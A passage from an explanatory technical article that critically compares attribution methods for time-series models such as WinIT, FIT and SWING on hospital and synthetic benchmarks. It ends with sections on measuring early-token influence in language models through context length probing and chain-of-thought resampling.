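WinIT's results are harder to explain, because its published definition should give $x_1$ credit for $f_1$. Suppose that β = δ = 1, that $x_1$ is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and that the generator is perfect and takes unlimited draws. WinIT is defined for class probabilities, so the calculation here replaces the difference between probabilities with the absolute difference between two forecasts.

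1. Remove $x_2$ and keep $x_1$. The generator's average substitute is $x_1$, so the forecast changes by $|x_2 - x_1| = |\varepsilon|$.
2. Remove both readings. The generator has no history, so its average substitute is 0 and the forecast changes by $|x_2| = |x_1 + \varepsilon|$.
3. Subtract the first effect from the second. The score of $x_1$ is $|x_1 + \varepsilon| - |\varepsilon|$.

For example, if $x_1$ is 2 and the noise is 0.5, then $x_2$ is 2.5. The first reading scores 2.0 and the second scores 0.5, although the model uses only the second.

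The average absolute value of a normal variable with mean 0 is about 0.80 times its standard deviation. The standard deviation of $x_1 + \varepsilon$ is √2, so the expected score is

$$\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\,(\sqrt{2} - 1) \approx 1.13 - 0.80 = 0.33$$

The preprint reports 0.00. Sampling noise doesn't explain the difference, because WinIT's usual three draws would raise the expected score to about 0.38. Averaging absolute scores, as a summary over many series might do, would also raise the score.

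Weaker links between the readings could explain part of the gap. The preprint doesn't state its coefficients, but its gradient results suggest some of them. The gradient with respect to $x_1$ is γ for $f_2$ and −γδ for $f_3$, and the reported sizes are 0.50 and 0.25, so γ and δ both seem to have a size of 0.5. With δ = 0.5 and β = 1, the expected WinIT score for $f_1$ falls to 0.09. The score would round to 0.00 only if β were about 0.05 or less.

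The scores for all three models help narrow down several other possible explanations. The table assumes β = 1, δ = 0.5 and, unless otherwise noted, γ = 0.5.

| Possible explanation | $f_1$ | $f_2$ | $f_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None: WinIT as published | 0.09 | 0.33 | 0.40 |
| The generator ignores the history | 0 | 0.24 | −0.20 |
| γ is −0.5, so the two effects in $f_2$ cancel | 0.09 | 0 | 0.40 |
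| The program turns a single output into a probability | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The program never scores the first reading | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reported in the preprint | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Only the last two explanations give three zeros. WinIT and FIT both expect class probabilities, as does at least one public implementation of FIT, Euranova's *muppet.explainers.fit*. The preprint's models each output a single real number. Softmax, a common function for turning outputs into probabilities, makes them add up to 1, so a single output always becomes 1. No removal could then change the prediction, and every score would be zero.

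The first reading, $x_1$, is also a problem because WinIT's generator has no earlier data from which to produce a substitute, so a program must either make up earlier data or skip that step. FIT needs a prediction from before the reading arrived, which these models don't make. A prediction window of one step would also give zero, because it would compare $x_1$ only with a forecast at step 1, which doesn't exist.

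None of this establishes what happened in the experiment, but the zeros for $f_1$ and $f_3$ are poor evidence that WinIT avoids crediting passed-on influence, and the zero for $f_2$ is poor evidence that it generally misses direct influence.

### When the two kinds of influence cancel

WinIT can miss a direct effect even when everything works as intended. With β = δ = 1 and γ = −1, the second model becomes

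$$f_2 = x_2 - x_1 = \varepsilon$$

This model forecasts from the change between the two readings, so it uses $x_1$. But a rise of 1 in $x_1$ lowers the forecast by 1 directly and raises it by 1 through $x_2$. Removing $x_2$ alone and removing both readings each change the forecast by $|\varepsilon|$, so $x_1$ scores zero on every series.

This matters because models that respond to a rise or fall in a measurement are common. For example, a monitor that raises an alarm when heart rate has just jumped compares the current heart rate with an earlier one, and WinIT may assign the earlier one a low score.

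The scores can also be equal but nonzero. If γ = −2βδ, the total effect of $x_1$ has the same size in $f_1$ and $f_2$ but the opposite sign. With unit coefficients, WinIT's expected score is 0.33 for both models, so no cut-off on the average score could separate the model that uses $x_1$ from the one that does not. The preprint uses this choice of γ to prove that scores based on $x_1$ alone fail conditional separation. It exempts WinIT from this criticism and describes it as one of the methods closest to meeting both conditions, but the same counterexample applies to WinIT.

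### Is passed-on influence an error?

Whether a score should include influence passed on through later observations depends on what the user wants to know. An engineer who needs to know whether an alarm would survive the loss of one reading needs a score for direct influence only. In the step-change example, losing the reading at step 5 has no effect on the alarm at step 7, so a score of 1.92 for step 5 would lead the engineer to the wrong record. A doctor who wants to know when the decisive change began needs a score that credits step 5. A score that credited only step 7 would describe the monitor accurately but would be little help in finding out what had happened to the patient.

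The preprint's two conditions are meant to answer the engineer's question, but they don't fully do so. In the noiseless case, a fourth model that forecasts $\beta\delta x_1$ and ignores $x_2$ agrees with $f_1$ on every possible series, so on-manifold evaluation requires the two models to have identical scores. Yet $f_1$ uses only $x_2$ and the fourth model uses only $x_1$, so a sensor failure at step 2 would make $f_1$'s forecast wrong without affecting the fourth model's.

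In the same series, once either $x_1$ or $x_2$ is known, the other gives no further information. Conditional separation therefore requires both readings to score zero, even though together they determine the forecast completely. One-at-a-time deletion failed in the same way with three high heart rates.

The preprint also suggests a test for real data. If an explanation marks an observation as having no direct link to the forecast, changing that observation while holding the others fixed should leave the forecast unchanged. For $f_3$, changing $x_1$ alone moves the forecast by −γδ, so the test would reject the answer that on-manifold evaluation requires, which is that $x_1$ has no direct link. Testing which observations a model uses sometimes requires giving it inputs that don't occur, and a method that rules out such inputs is less able to identify those observations.

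Some methods for correlated data instead give the credit to the newest reading. Yachouti, Perrin and Garnier, in *Towards History-aware Sensitivity Analysis For Time Series*, split the variance of an output into a part that current inputs can account for and a part that only past inputs can. Suppose the output equals the previous value of a single input, and neighbouring values have a correlation of 0.9. The current value has no direct influence, but it predicts the previous one so well that it gets 81 per cent of the variance, and the past gets only 19 per cent. With a correlation of 0.69, about the lowest in their linear tests, the current share would be 48 per cent.

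When two readings share information, WinIT tends to credit the earlier one, while the method of Yachouti and colleagues credits the later one. Neither choice follows from the model, so the timing each method reports partly reflects a convention. For a prediction that matters, it seems sensible to compute the difference score and also replace readings one at a time. If an early reading scores highly in the first test but not in the second, its influence is either passed on through later readings or duplicated by them. Replacing only the latest reading can then help distinguish these cases, as it did for the three monitors.

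### Impulse responses

Economists have long measured direct and passed-on effects together. An impulse response is the effect of a one-time shock on later values of a series. Lin and Ding (2025), in *Unifying regression-based and design-based causal inference in time-series experiments*, give the standard formula for an autoregressive model, in which each value depends on the previous p values with weights $\phi_1$ to $\phi_p$. The response after j steps is

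$$\Psi_0 = 1, \qquad \Psi_j = \sum_{k=1}^{\min(p,j)} \phi_k\,\Psi_{j-k}$$

Suppose the weight is 0.5 on the previous value and 0.2 on the one before that. A shock of 1 has an effect of 0.5 after one step and 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.45 after two. Of that 0.45, 0.2 is direct and 0.25 has passed through the value in between. If the second weight were −0.25, the direct and indirect parts would cancel and the effect after two steps would be zero, the same kind of cancellation as in $f_2$.

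An impulse response therefore resembles a score that includes passed-on influence, and the weights $\phi_k$ resemble direct influence. Economists report both and treat neither as a mistaken version of the other. An impulse response is only loosely similar to WinIT, though, because it measures the signed effect of a specified shock, while WinIT compares the sizes of the effects of two removals and regenerates only one feature.

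### Why neither score is a causal claim about the world

Both kinds of influence describe a model's predictions. Direct influence is how the output changes when the input data change, and changing a number in a hospital record does not affect the patient. The generator learns only which values tend to occur together, so passed-on influence does not necessarily reflect a real process, even though it follows one reading into the next.

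Two different processes could produce the series for $f_1$. In one, $x_1$ is the dose of a drug and $x_2$ is the amount still in the blood an hour later, so changing the dose would change $x_2$. In the other, $x_1$ and $x_2$ are thermometer readings of the same fever, and changing the first reading would not change the second. If the two processes have the same joint distribution, a generator trained on either produces the same substitutes, and WinIT's expected score is 0.33 in both cases. In the first case, the score corresponds to something an intervention on $x_1$ would do, but in the second it does not.

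Causal knowledge from outside the data can separate the two cases. Causal Shapley values use this knowledge to measure how the forecast would change if someone set an observation to a given value. With unit coefficients, they would give $x_1$ an average absolute score of 0.40 in the drug case and zero in the thermometer case. In a talk on this approach, Bucur (2025) recommended it for explaining the causal process that generates the data. It requires at least a partial causal diagram, which may be very hard to draw for hundreds of hospital measurements.

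Carlson and Shephard (2026), in *When are time series predictions causal?*, work out when a difference between two predictions does equal a causal effect. They consider an assignment, such as a treatment, chosen at time t, and an outcome h steps later. The comparison is

$$E[Y_{t+h} \mid X_t, D_{1:t-1}, A_t = a] - E[Y_{t+h} \mid X_t, D_{1:t-1}, A_t = a']$$

Here Y is the outcome, A is the assignment, $X_t$ is the other information available when someone chooses A, and $D_{1:t-1}$ is all earlier data. The difference equals the average causal effect for cases with that history if A is independent of how the outcome would have turned out under either option, given the history and $X_t$.

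Hospital treatment often violates this condition. Suppose a drug lowers every patient's risk of death by 0.10. Without it, the risk is 0.60 for severely ill patients and 0.20 for mildly ill patients, and the two groups are equally large. Doctors give the drug to 90 per cent of the severely ill and 10 per cent of the mildly ill, but the data don't record severity. The risk is then 0.46 among treated patients and 0.24 among the others. An accurate model's prediction would be 0.22 higher for patients who received the drug, and an attribution score of 0.22 would correctly describe the model. Reading that score as a causal effect would make a helpful drug look harmful. If the data included severity, comparing patients of equal severity would recover the true effect of −0.10.

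The same caution applies to Granger causality, which tests whether the past of one series improves predictions of another. Carlson and Shephard say that, despite its name, it concerns prediction.

Randomisation removes the problem with severity. Lin and Ding study experiments that repeatedly assign one person or system to treatment or control at random, such as a hedge fund's experiment that randomly sent large orders to human traders or to algorithms. They rescale the treatments by their known probabilities, then regress each outcome on the current and past treatments. As the experiment gets longer, the coefficients approach the average effect of a treatment at each lag, even if the linear model is wrong.

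But the causal effect measured in such an experiment may still differ from an input's direct influence on a model. Suppose a randomly assigned drug immediately lowers heart rate by 8 beats per minute, and half the remaining effect survives each step. Two steps later, heart rate is still 2 beats per minute lower because of the drug. If a forecaster uses only the latest heart rate, the drug record has no direct influence on its forecast. WinIT leaves the heart rates at their real values, so it correctly gives the drug record a score of zero for this forecaster, even though the drug is still affecting heart rate.

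"Direct" can also mean different things. Carlson and Shephard distinguish the total effect of an assignment, which includes any changes it causes in later assignments, from a direct effect that leaves later assignments as they were. If today's antibiotic leads a doctor to prescribe less tomorrow, only the total effect includes the effect of the smaller dose. Their direct effect still includes any effect that passes through tomorrow's temperature. Direct influence on a prediction holds that temperature fixed as well, so the same treatment could have a large direct effect in their sense but no direct influence on the model's prediction.

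## Tests on clinical data and what the test procedure decides

For a real patient record, nobody knows which observations the model used. Researchers therefore test explanations indirectly, by removing the observations that a method ranks highest, running the model again, and measuring how much its predictions worsen. If the ranking is right, the predictions should worsen a lot.

The damage can be a loss of accuracy or a change in the model's output. Accuracy usually means the AUC, which for a mortality model is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who died had a higher predicted risk than one who survived. *TIMING* argues that a drop in AUC reflects the quality of the model as well as the explanation. Suppose a monitor has wrongly learned to treat readings from a faulty sensor as a sign of danger. An explanation that identifies those readings is correct, but removing them improves the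 predictions, so the explanation appears to fail. Measuring the change in output avoids this problem because it doesn't use the patients' outcomes.

Both versions of the test still remove observations, so the problem of repeated information returns. Replacing one of several similar heart rate readings may not change the model's prediction, so a method could rank the right reading first and its score would not reflect that.

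### Three masking rules

Leung and colleagues compare three rules for how much to remove (or "mask") when a method marks an observation as important:

- END replaces the marked reading and every later reading of the same feature with the last value before it. Tonekaboni and colleagues used this rule to test FIT.
- STD starts in the same way but stops when the feature's real value differs from the marked reading by more than a chosen number of standard deviations, which is one in these experiments.
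- STD-BAL applies STD to the observations in order of importance until it has masked a fixed number of readings.

Suppose a patient's heart rate is 80 at step 4, then 130, 132 and 131 at steps 5 to 7, and 85 from step 8 on, and the standard deviation is 15. If a method marks step 5, END replaces every value from step 5 to the end of the record with 80. STD replaces only steps 5 to 7, because the 85 at step 8 is more than one standard deviation below the 130 at step 5.

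The table shows the results of applying these rules to two monitors from earlier sections. The first is the toy monitor, in which a spike at step 5 sets off a lasting alarm at step 7. The second raises an alarm if any of the last three heart rates is above 120. Each cell shows how far the alarm probability falls at step 7.

| Marked observation | END | STD | Replacing only that reading |
|---|---|---|---|
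| Toy monitor: the spike at step 5 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Toy monitor: an ordinary reading of feature 1 at step 3 | 0.96 | 0 | 0 |
| Toy monitor: the reading of feature 1 at step 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Heart-rate monitor: the first high reading, at step 5 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0 |

END gives full credit for marking step 3, two steps before the spike, because it also removes the spike. It penalises explanations that mark a step too late but not those that mark one too early. STD stops at the spike, so it gives credit only for the right step. Both rules handle the repeated heart rates correctly, but replacing a single reading does not.

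END also replaces very different amounts of data for different methods. A hospital record in Leung and colleagues' experiment has 28 features over 48 hours, or 1,344 readings. If a method's top 50 observations include every feature at hour 2, END replaces 1,316 of them. If the top 50 all fall in the last two hours, it replaces at most 56 readings.

STD-BAL makes the amounts equal but creates a different bias, against methods that pick out long, stable stretches. A blood value that stays steady for 40 hours uses 40 readings of the allowance, while a brief spike uses one, so fewer of these methods' choices get tested.

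### WinIT on hospital mortality

The main clinical test of WinIT uses the MIMIC-III mortality task, where a recurrent network with an AUC of 0.81 predicts death in hospital from the 48 hourly steps. WinIT's window was ten steps. Leung and colleagues masked either the highest-scoring 5 per cent of observations across all test patients or the top 50 in each patient's record. These are the results under END:

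| Method | AUC drop, top 5% | AUC drop, top 50 | Output change, top 5% | Output change, top 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WinIT | 0.098 | 0.099 | 0.080 | 0.079 |
| Dynamask | 0.068 | 0.082 | 0.068 | 0.076 |
| FIT | 0.066 | 0.073 | 0.056 | 0.070 |
| AFO | 0.049 | 0.066 | 0.050 | 0.060 |
| FO | 0.047 | 0.067 | 0.045 | 0.057 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.025 | 0.021 | 0.031 | 0.029 |
| GradSHAP | 0.022 | 0.021 | 0.030 | 0.027 |
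| Integrated Gradients | 0.021 | 0.020 | 0.030 | 0.027 |

Masking WinIT's top 5 per cent lowers the AUC from 0.81 to about 0.71. WinIT leads in every column, but sometimes narrowly. For the output change with the top 50 masked, it leads Dynamask by only 0.003, and each method's figure has a standard deviation of 0.004.

The low scores of the gradient methods partly reflect the masking rule. Integrated Gradients mostly marks the last few hours, where END has little left to remove, while WinIT, Dynamask and AFO mark observations spread more evenly over the stay. When Leung and colleagues switched to STD and STD-BAL, the gradient methods changed rank relative to FO, AFO and FIT. WinIT stayed first under all three rules, although its AUC drop for the top 50 shrank from 0.099 to 0.076 under STD. The trend was similar for a deeper recurrent network, an LSTM and a convolutional network. WinIT's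 first place is therefore fairly well supported on this task, but the order of the methods below it depends on the masking rule.

However, this is only weak evidence about delayed influence. FIT, a single-step score, should do badly on a test that depends on delayed effects, but it nearly matched Dynamask for the top 5 per cent. As explained earlier, a fixed outcome such as death in hospital suits FIT. WinIT may have done best because it found delayed effects, but it also removes whole runs of readings, which could help on any task with repeated measurements.

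### Tied scores on the State data

Tests on artificial data avoid masking, but the scoring rule can matter just as much. In the State dataset, a hidden process switches between two states, and the label at each step depends on one feature in the first state and on another in the second. *TIMING* describes a version with three features and 200 steps, so each sequence has 600 observations.

Dynamask's AUPRC on State fell from 0.278 to 0.038 under the stricter calculation mentioned earlier, because large groups of observations have almost the same score. Suppose 10 of 600 observations are correct, and a mask gives the same top score to 100 observations, 5 of them correct. The other 500 share the lowest score. The precision–recall curve then has only three points:

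| Observations included | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 (by convention) |
| The top 100 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| All 600 | 1 | 0.017 |

Joining these points with straight lines gives an area of 0.28. Most of it lies under the line from a precision of 1 down to 0.05, although the mask never reaches a precision between those values. Average precision, the stricter calculation, uses only the precision the mask reaches at each point and gives 0.03. These made-up numbers are close to Dynamask's real ones.

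Ties affect the mean rank in the same way. In this example, the mean rank is 51 if tied observations take the best place in their group and about 200 if they take the average place. Dynamask's actual mean rank went from 80 to 180. WinIT's average precision stayed at 0.26 and FIT's fell only from 0.230 to 0.194, so the stricter rule moved Dynamask from first place to third.

The same problem weakens Dynamask's result on Delayed Spike, where its AUPRC was 0.502 and its mean rank was 1.13. A map that gave all 240 observations the same score would have an AUPRC of (1 + 1/240)/2, or 0.502, and a mean rank of 1. The results are therefore poor evidence that Dynamask singled out the spike, although its design should still let it detect delayed effects.

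The answer key for State also differs between studies. Leung and colleagues count only the observations that make the label change, while *TIMING* counts the active feature at every step. This may be why DeepLIFT has an AUPRC of 0.022 in Leung and colleagues' tests but an area under the precision curve of 0.926 in *TIMING*.

### Adding up the changes one removal at a time

As noted earlier, readings with opposite effects can cancel when a test removes them together. *TIMING* introduced the cumulative prediction difference (CPD) to fix this. It removes the K highest-ranked observations one after another and adds up the changes:

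$$\text{CPD} = \sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\big\|F(x_k^{\uparrow}) - F(x_{k+1}^{\uparrow})\big\|_1$$

Here F gives the model's predicted probabilities and $x_k^{\uparrow}$ is the record without its k highest-ranked observations. Suppose a patient's risk is 0.5, and one reading raises it by 0.3 while another lowers it by 0.3. Removing them in that order takes the risk to 0.2 and then back to 0.5. Each removal changes both outcome probabilities by 0.3, so the CPD is 1.2.

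Cumulative prediction preservation (CPP) does the same with the lowest-ranked observations. A low CPP is good, because removing unimportant observations should change little.

CPD adds up the sizes of all the changes in the prediction, so back-and-forth movement raises the score even if the prediction ends where it started. *TIMING* warns that a method could inflate its CPD by deliberately alternating between observations that raise and lower the prediction, and recommends ranking by absolute score instead.

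CPD also sometimes ranks methods differently than a comparison with the known answer does. On Switch-Feature, an artificial dataset whose informative feature changes over time, ContraLSP found more of the correct observations than TIMING, with an area under the recall curve of 0.851 against 0.434. But TIMING had the higher CPD, 0.208 against 0.158. *TIMING* argues that CPD is closer to what the model does, because a trained model need not use the features that generated the labels. That is possible, but the comparison doesn't rule out the simpler explanation that CPD rewards something other than finding the right observations.

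### The Delta-XAI benchmark

Kim and colleagues, none of whom worked on WinIT, later tested it against 14 other methods, including SWING, which they designed. Three of them had also developed TIMING and CPD.

The main task is to predict whether a patient will die within 24 hours, using the last 48 hours of MIMIC-III data. The methods explain the change in an LSTM's prediction from one hour to the next. The test then removes 50 observations one at a time and replaces each with the last known value (forward fill).

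Kim and colleagues report CPD, CPP and "macro" versions of both. The macro versions average each observation's scores over neighbouring prediction times before ranking, so they suit methods that find observations with a lasting effect. Each measure has an area version, which gives more credit for ranking the most important observations first. Kim and colleagues also compute the correlation between the scores and the actual changes in output. The table gives a selection, with all columns except the last multiplied by 1,000.

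| Method | CPD (higher is better) | Macro CPD (higher) | CPP (lower) | Macro CPP (lower) | Correlation (higher) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWING | 23.87 | 22.27 | 17.76 | 18.20 | 0.40 |
| WinIT | 19.64 | 24.87 | 29.22 | 26.11 | 0.21 |
| Integrated Gradients | 13.42 | 16.14 | 33.55 | 29.46 | 0.17 |
| AFO | 13.24 | 17.16 | 36.13 | 24.13 | 0.28 |
| FIT | 3.40 | 7.11 | 35.52 | 12.07 | 0.06 |

WinIT ranks second to SWING on CPD and CPP and first on macro CPD. Macro CPD is the closest of these measures to WinIT's definition of importance, since both average over several predictions. WinIT does less well at identifying unimportant observations after averaging. It ranks fifth of 15 methods on macro CPP, eighth on the area version, and fourth on correlation. FIT has the best macro CPP but the worst macro CPD, so neither the observations it ranks highest nor those it ranks lowest affect the output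 much after averaging.

For every method except SWING, CPP was higher than CPD, meaning that removing the 50 observations ranked least important moved the output more than removing the 50 ranked most important. A random ranking should have equal CPD and CPP on average, so this result would imply that 14 of the 15 methods rank observations worse than chance. That seems unlikely, which casts doubt on the test itself. The removal rule might be responsible. For example, low-ranked observations may often come from the start of the window, where forward fill has no earlier value to copy, and whatever replaces them could have a large effect.

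The benchmark also consists mostly of tiny changes in prediction. Kim and colleagues report separate results for predictions that changed by at least 0.1 and for those that changed by less. The overall averages imply that only about 0.7 per cent of cases changed by at least 0.1. The methods differ less on these larger changes, which are the ones a doctor would probably ask about. SWING's CPD is 1.4 times that of Integrated Gradients on them, compared with 1.8 times over all cases.

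WinIT's position varies a lot in the other experiments:

| Test | WinIT's CPD | Integrated Gradients' CPD | SWING's CPD |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-III, LSTM | 19.64 | 13.42 | 23.87 |
| MIMIC-III, transformer | 17.20 | 16.33 | 25.50 |
| MIMIC-III, convolutional network | 23.15 | 28.68 | 44.02 |
| MIMIC-III, LSTM, predictions 6 hours apart | 52.98 | 44.17 | 51.46 |
| PhysioNet 2019, early signs of sepsis | 1.86 | 2.68 | 3.10 |
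| Activity, recognising human movements | 6.62 | 19.80 | 21.77 |

WinIT has the highest CPD of the six methods compared when predictions are six hours apart, but by far the lowest macro CPD. It has no result for a 24-hour gap because its generator could not produce substitutes over such a long stretch, which is a practical limit on using WinIT for slow changes.

### How much the substitute matters

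Kim and colleagues chose forward fill after comparing three substitutes on MIMIC-III, using SWING's ranking each time. They also used a generative model's error to measure how implausible the altered records were.

With forward fill, the CPD was 12.98 (again multiplied by 1,000) and the implausibility score was 0.093. Using averages instead raised them to 14.85 and 0.222, and using zeros raised them to 28.12 and 0.840.

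Replacing values with zero instead of the last known value more than doubles the measured effect, even though the ranking is the same. Kim and colleagues conclude that much of the extra effect comes from off-distribution inputs. (SWING's CPD with forward fill is lower here than in the main benchmark, so the two runs must have used different settings.)

Forward fill is probably the most realistic of the three for hospital data, where many values are already copies of earlier ones. But those copies also make it a weak way to remove information. If a lactate result of 3 arrives at ten o'clock and the system repeats it every hour, replacing the eleven o'clock value with the previous one changes nothing. Replacing only the ten o'clock value leaves the later copies in place. When a result affects predictions through its copies, the test therefore shows little of that effect until most of the copies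 are removed. END would remove the result and its copies together.

The choice of substitute can change the methods' ranking as well as their scores. When *TIMING* replaced 10 per cent of the observations in each MIMIC-III record with zeros, the TIMING method had a CPD of 0.597, Integrated Gradients 0.549 and GradSHAP 0.522. When it used averages instead, TIMING and GradSHAP tied at 0.250 and Integrated Gradients had 0.243. TIMING's advantage on this task therefore depends largely on masking with zeros. On the boiler measurements, TIMING leads clearly with both substitutes.

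The use of zeros as substitutes may also help explain contradictory results for WinIT. In *TIMING*'s mortality test, the CPD of Integrated Gradients was 17 times WinIT's, while in the Delta-XAI benchmark WinIT's was about 1.5 times that of Integrated Gradients. The two tests use different tasks and models, and one explains a prediction while the other explains a change, but they also replace readings with different values. Suppose a patient's heart rate has been 130 for hours, far above the average. In standardised data, zero is the average, so replacing one reading with zero changes it a lot, while replacing it with the previous reading changes nothing. Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline tends to give such a reading a high score. WinIT's generator predicts another reading near 130, so WinIT gives it a low one. Each method does better when the test's substitute values are similar to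 its own.

### A test that SWING did not win

The test by Rajkumar and colleagues on 50 changes in a temperature score, mentioned earlier, compared SWING with four other methods. It masked up to eight sensor values with zeros, in the order each method ranked them. The measure is

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big[\,|\Delta s| - |\Delta s^{(k)}|\,\Big], \qquad K = 8$$

Here Δs is the original change in the anomaly score and $\Delta s^{(k)}$ is the change after masking the top k values in both windows. A positive result means that masking made the change smaller, as it should if those values caused it.

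| Method | Average result | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | 0.0261 | −0.0103 to 0.0677 |
| Integrated Gradients, zero baseline | 0.0236 | −0.0149 to 0.0697 |
| LIME | 0.0106 | −0.0154 to 0.0453 |
| Integrated Gradients between neighbouring windows | 0.0061 | −0.0414 to 0.0533 |
| SWING | −0.0154 | −0.0588 to 0.0309 |

LIME fits a simple linear model to the effects of random changes in the input. In paired comparisons, SWING did worse than KernelSHAP, LIME and zero-baseline Integrated Gradients, with 95 per cent intervals that exclude a tie.

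All five intervals in the table include zero, so no method reliably found values whose removal shrank the change. The intervals are probably too narrow, because the 50 cases come from at most 13 fault periods and neighbouring cases resemble each other.

This measure also treats opposing effects differently from CPD. Suppose an anomaly score rises by 0.30, and masking one sensor increases the rise to 0.40. A method that ranks that sensor first gets −0.10, whereas CPD would count the same movement in the method's favour. SWING's negative average could therefore mean that it ranked irrelevant values highly, or that it correctly found values that opposed the change.

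### Whether the tests reward delayed influence

In most of these tests, the winning method replaces observations in much the same way as the test does:

| Test | How the test replaces a value | Winning method | What the winning method compares a value with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leung and colleagues, mortality | Last earlier value, held to the end of the record | WinIT | Generated values, from the observation to the prediction |
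| *TIMING*, mortality | Zero | TIMING | Zero |
| Kim and colleagues, risk changes | Last known value | SWING | Mostly the previous value in the same position |
| Rajkumar and colleagues, temperature changes | Zero, the average in standardised data | KernelSHAP | Values from training records |

The results still have some value despite this pattern. WinIT kept its lead under STD and STD-BAL, which match its own removals less closely than END does, and TIMING did well on several data sets with averages as the substitute. But a win on one substitute shouldn't count as evidence that a method finds the right observations in general. A fairer comparison would report every method under several substitutes, as Leung and colleagues did for masking rules.

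None of the hospital tests separates delayed influence from same-step influence, because an observation counts if removing it changes the output, whatever the lag. Kim and colleagues split their results by the size of the change and by whether the predicted class changed, but not by lag. A simple addition would be to repeat the test with each method limited to removing observations at least, say, six hours old. If delayed influence matters for the task, single-step scores should then perform worse than windowed scores.

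Delayed Spike is the only test in the Delta-XAI benchmark with a known delay, and WinIT's results on it are puzzling. WinIT has the highest CPD of the six methods tested (427, against 318 for SWING), but also the highest CPP (398, against 3 for SWING). Removing its lowest-ranked observations therefore changes the output almost as much as removing its highest-ranked ones. According to the area versions of the two metrics, the change comes on average after about 37 removals from the top of WinIT's ranking but after only about seven from the bottom, so something important, quite possibly the spike, must often be ranked near the bottom.

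This seems to contradict WinIT's near-perfect result in Leung and colleagues' own test on the same kind of data. The most likely reason is how the test handled negative scores. WinIT can give an influential observation a large negative score, especially when it explains a change instead of a single prediction. For methods that report the direction of an effect, Kim and colleagues ranked observations by absolute score. *TIMING* classes WinIT among the methods that report only the size of an effect. If Kim and colleagues treated it that way in the test, they would have kept the minus signs and ranked observations with large negative scores at the bottom. Repeating the test with absolute WinIT scores would show whether this explains the difference.

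## Early words and later output in language models

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. At every step, it reads all the text so far and gives each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. It then picks one at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the text. Each token is therefore an observation, followed by a new prediction.

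A language model's output becomes part of its later input, so an early word can affect a later one in two ways. The model may use the early word directly when predicting the later one, or the early word may change the words in between, which in turn affect the later one. *From Candidate Tokens to Final Outcomes* (2026) cites several studies in which a single token at a critical position changed the rest of a model's reasoning and its final answer.

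The second route is a form of passed-on influence, which is easier to measure in text than in patient records. WinIT needs a generator to measure it, but a language model produces the later text itself, so rerunning the model with a different early word shows the actual effect on that text.

### Fixed and regenerated continuations

One way to measure an early token's effect is to change it, keep all the later text the same, and see how the probability of a later token changes. This method uses a fixed continuation. The other method uses a regenerated continuation, where the model writes everything after the changed token again.

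Suppose a prompt asks for the length of a marathon in metric units, and the model answers "kilometres: 42". If the prompt contains "metric", the model writes "kilometres" with probability 0.95 and "miles" with probability 0.05. If it contains "imperial", these probabilities swap. The number depends only on the unit. The model writes "42" with probability 0.98 after "kilometres" and 0.01 after "miles".

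Changing "metric" to "imperial" while keeping the continuation fixed leaves "kilometres" in place, so the probability of "42" doesn't change. If the model regenerates the continuation after the change, it usually writes "miles" instead, and the probability of "42" is 0.05 × 0.98 + 0.95 × 0.01, or about 0.06.

| Probability of "42" | Prompt says "metric" | Prompt says "imperial" | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
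| Fixed continuation | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0 |
| Regenerated continuation | 0.93 | 0.06 | 0.87 |

A deletion can also affect fixed text more than regenerated text. Suppose a model works out a subtotal and uses it three lines later. Deleting the subtotal while keeping the rest of the text fixed may make the later line very hard to predict. If the model instead rewrites everything after the deletion, it may recalculate the subtotal and reach the same answer.

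Scoring a fixed continuation takes one run of the model per change, while regenerating the continuation takes many runs because the model picks tokens at random. With 100 continuations, an estimated probability near 0.5 is typically off by about 0.05.

### Context length probing

In *Black-box language model explanation by context length probing*, Cífka and Liutkus (2022) keep the text fixed and vary how much of it the model receives. To explain the prediction at step b, they run the model on just the token before it, then on the two tokens before it, and so on. Each earlier token's score is the change in the prediction when that token is added to the context.

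Let $P_{a:b}$ be the prediction from tokens a to b only. Its distance from the prediction with the full text is

$$D(a,b) = D_{KL}\big(P_{1:b}\,\|\,P_{a:b}\big)$$

and the score of token a is D(a+1, b) − D(a, b). If the prediction is 1.5 nats from the full-text prediction without token a and 0.4 nats away with it, the token scores 1.1. In a passage that ends "mortally afraid of birds", the words "owl" and "swoop", from a few lines earlier, produced some of the largest drops.

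The score has the same form as WinIT's difference score, but context length probing removes the oldest text first, while WinIT removes the latest readings first. When information is repeated, WinIT therefore credits the first occurrence and context length probing credits the last. For example, if a name appears three times and any one mention would be enough, context length probing gives a score only to the third. Cífka and Liutkus warn that a high score means a token is informative given the text that follows it, not that it is important in isolation. As with WinIT, scores can be negative and their sum telescopes. Here the sum is D(b, b), the distance when the model reads only the last token.

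Removing the oldest text first suits language models because the removed words don't need to be replaced. Developers usually train these models on long runs of text cut into chunks at arbitrary points, so a passage that starts mid-sentence resembles their training data.

Cífka and Liutkus tested three models with up to 6.1 billion parameters on eight English documents, 20,672 tokens in all. Most of the improvement in prediction came from contexts of 8 to 256 tokens, and scores shrank steadily with distance, but predictions of names kept improving as the context grew. These results concern fixed text, so they don't show that distant words matter little. In the marathon example, context length probing would give "metric" a score of zero for the prediction of "42".

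### Thought Anchors

Reasoning models write out their working, called a chain of thought, before they answer. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) regenerated this working to find which sentences matter. They chose ten maths problems that the model R1-Distill-Qwen-14B solved between 25 and 75 per cent of the time, and took one correct and one incorrect solution to each. The 20 solutions averaged 144 sentences and about 4,200 tokens.

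To score a sentence, they did the following:

1. Cut the solution off just before the sentence, let the model finish it 100 times and record the final answers.
2. Cut it off just after the sentence and do the same.
3. Discard any continuation from the first group that begins with a sentence of much the same meaning as the original.
4. Compute the KL divergence between the two distributions of final answers.

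Continuations that start after one sentence also serve as those that start before the next, so a solution of average length needs about 14,400 in total.

Sentences that set out a plan or expressed doubt, including those that went back on an earlier step, scored higher than calculations and recalled facts. An older test, which interrupts the model after each sentence and makes it answer immediately, had ranked calculations highest.

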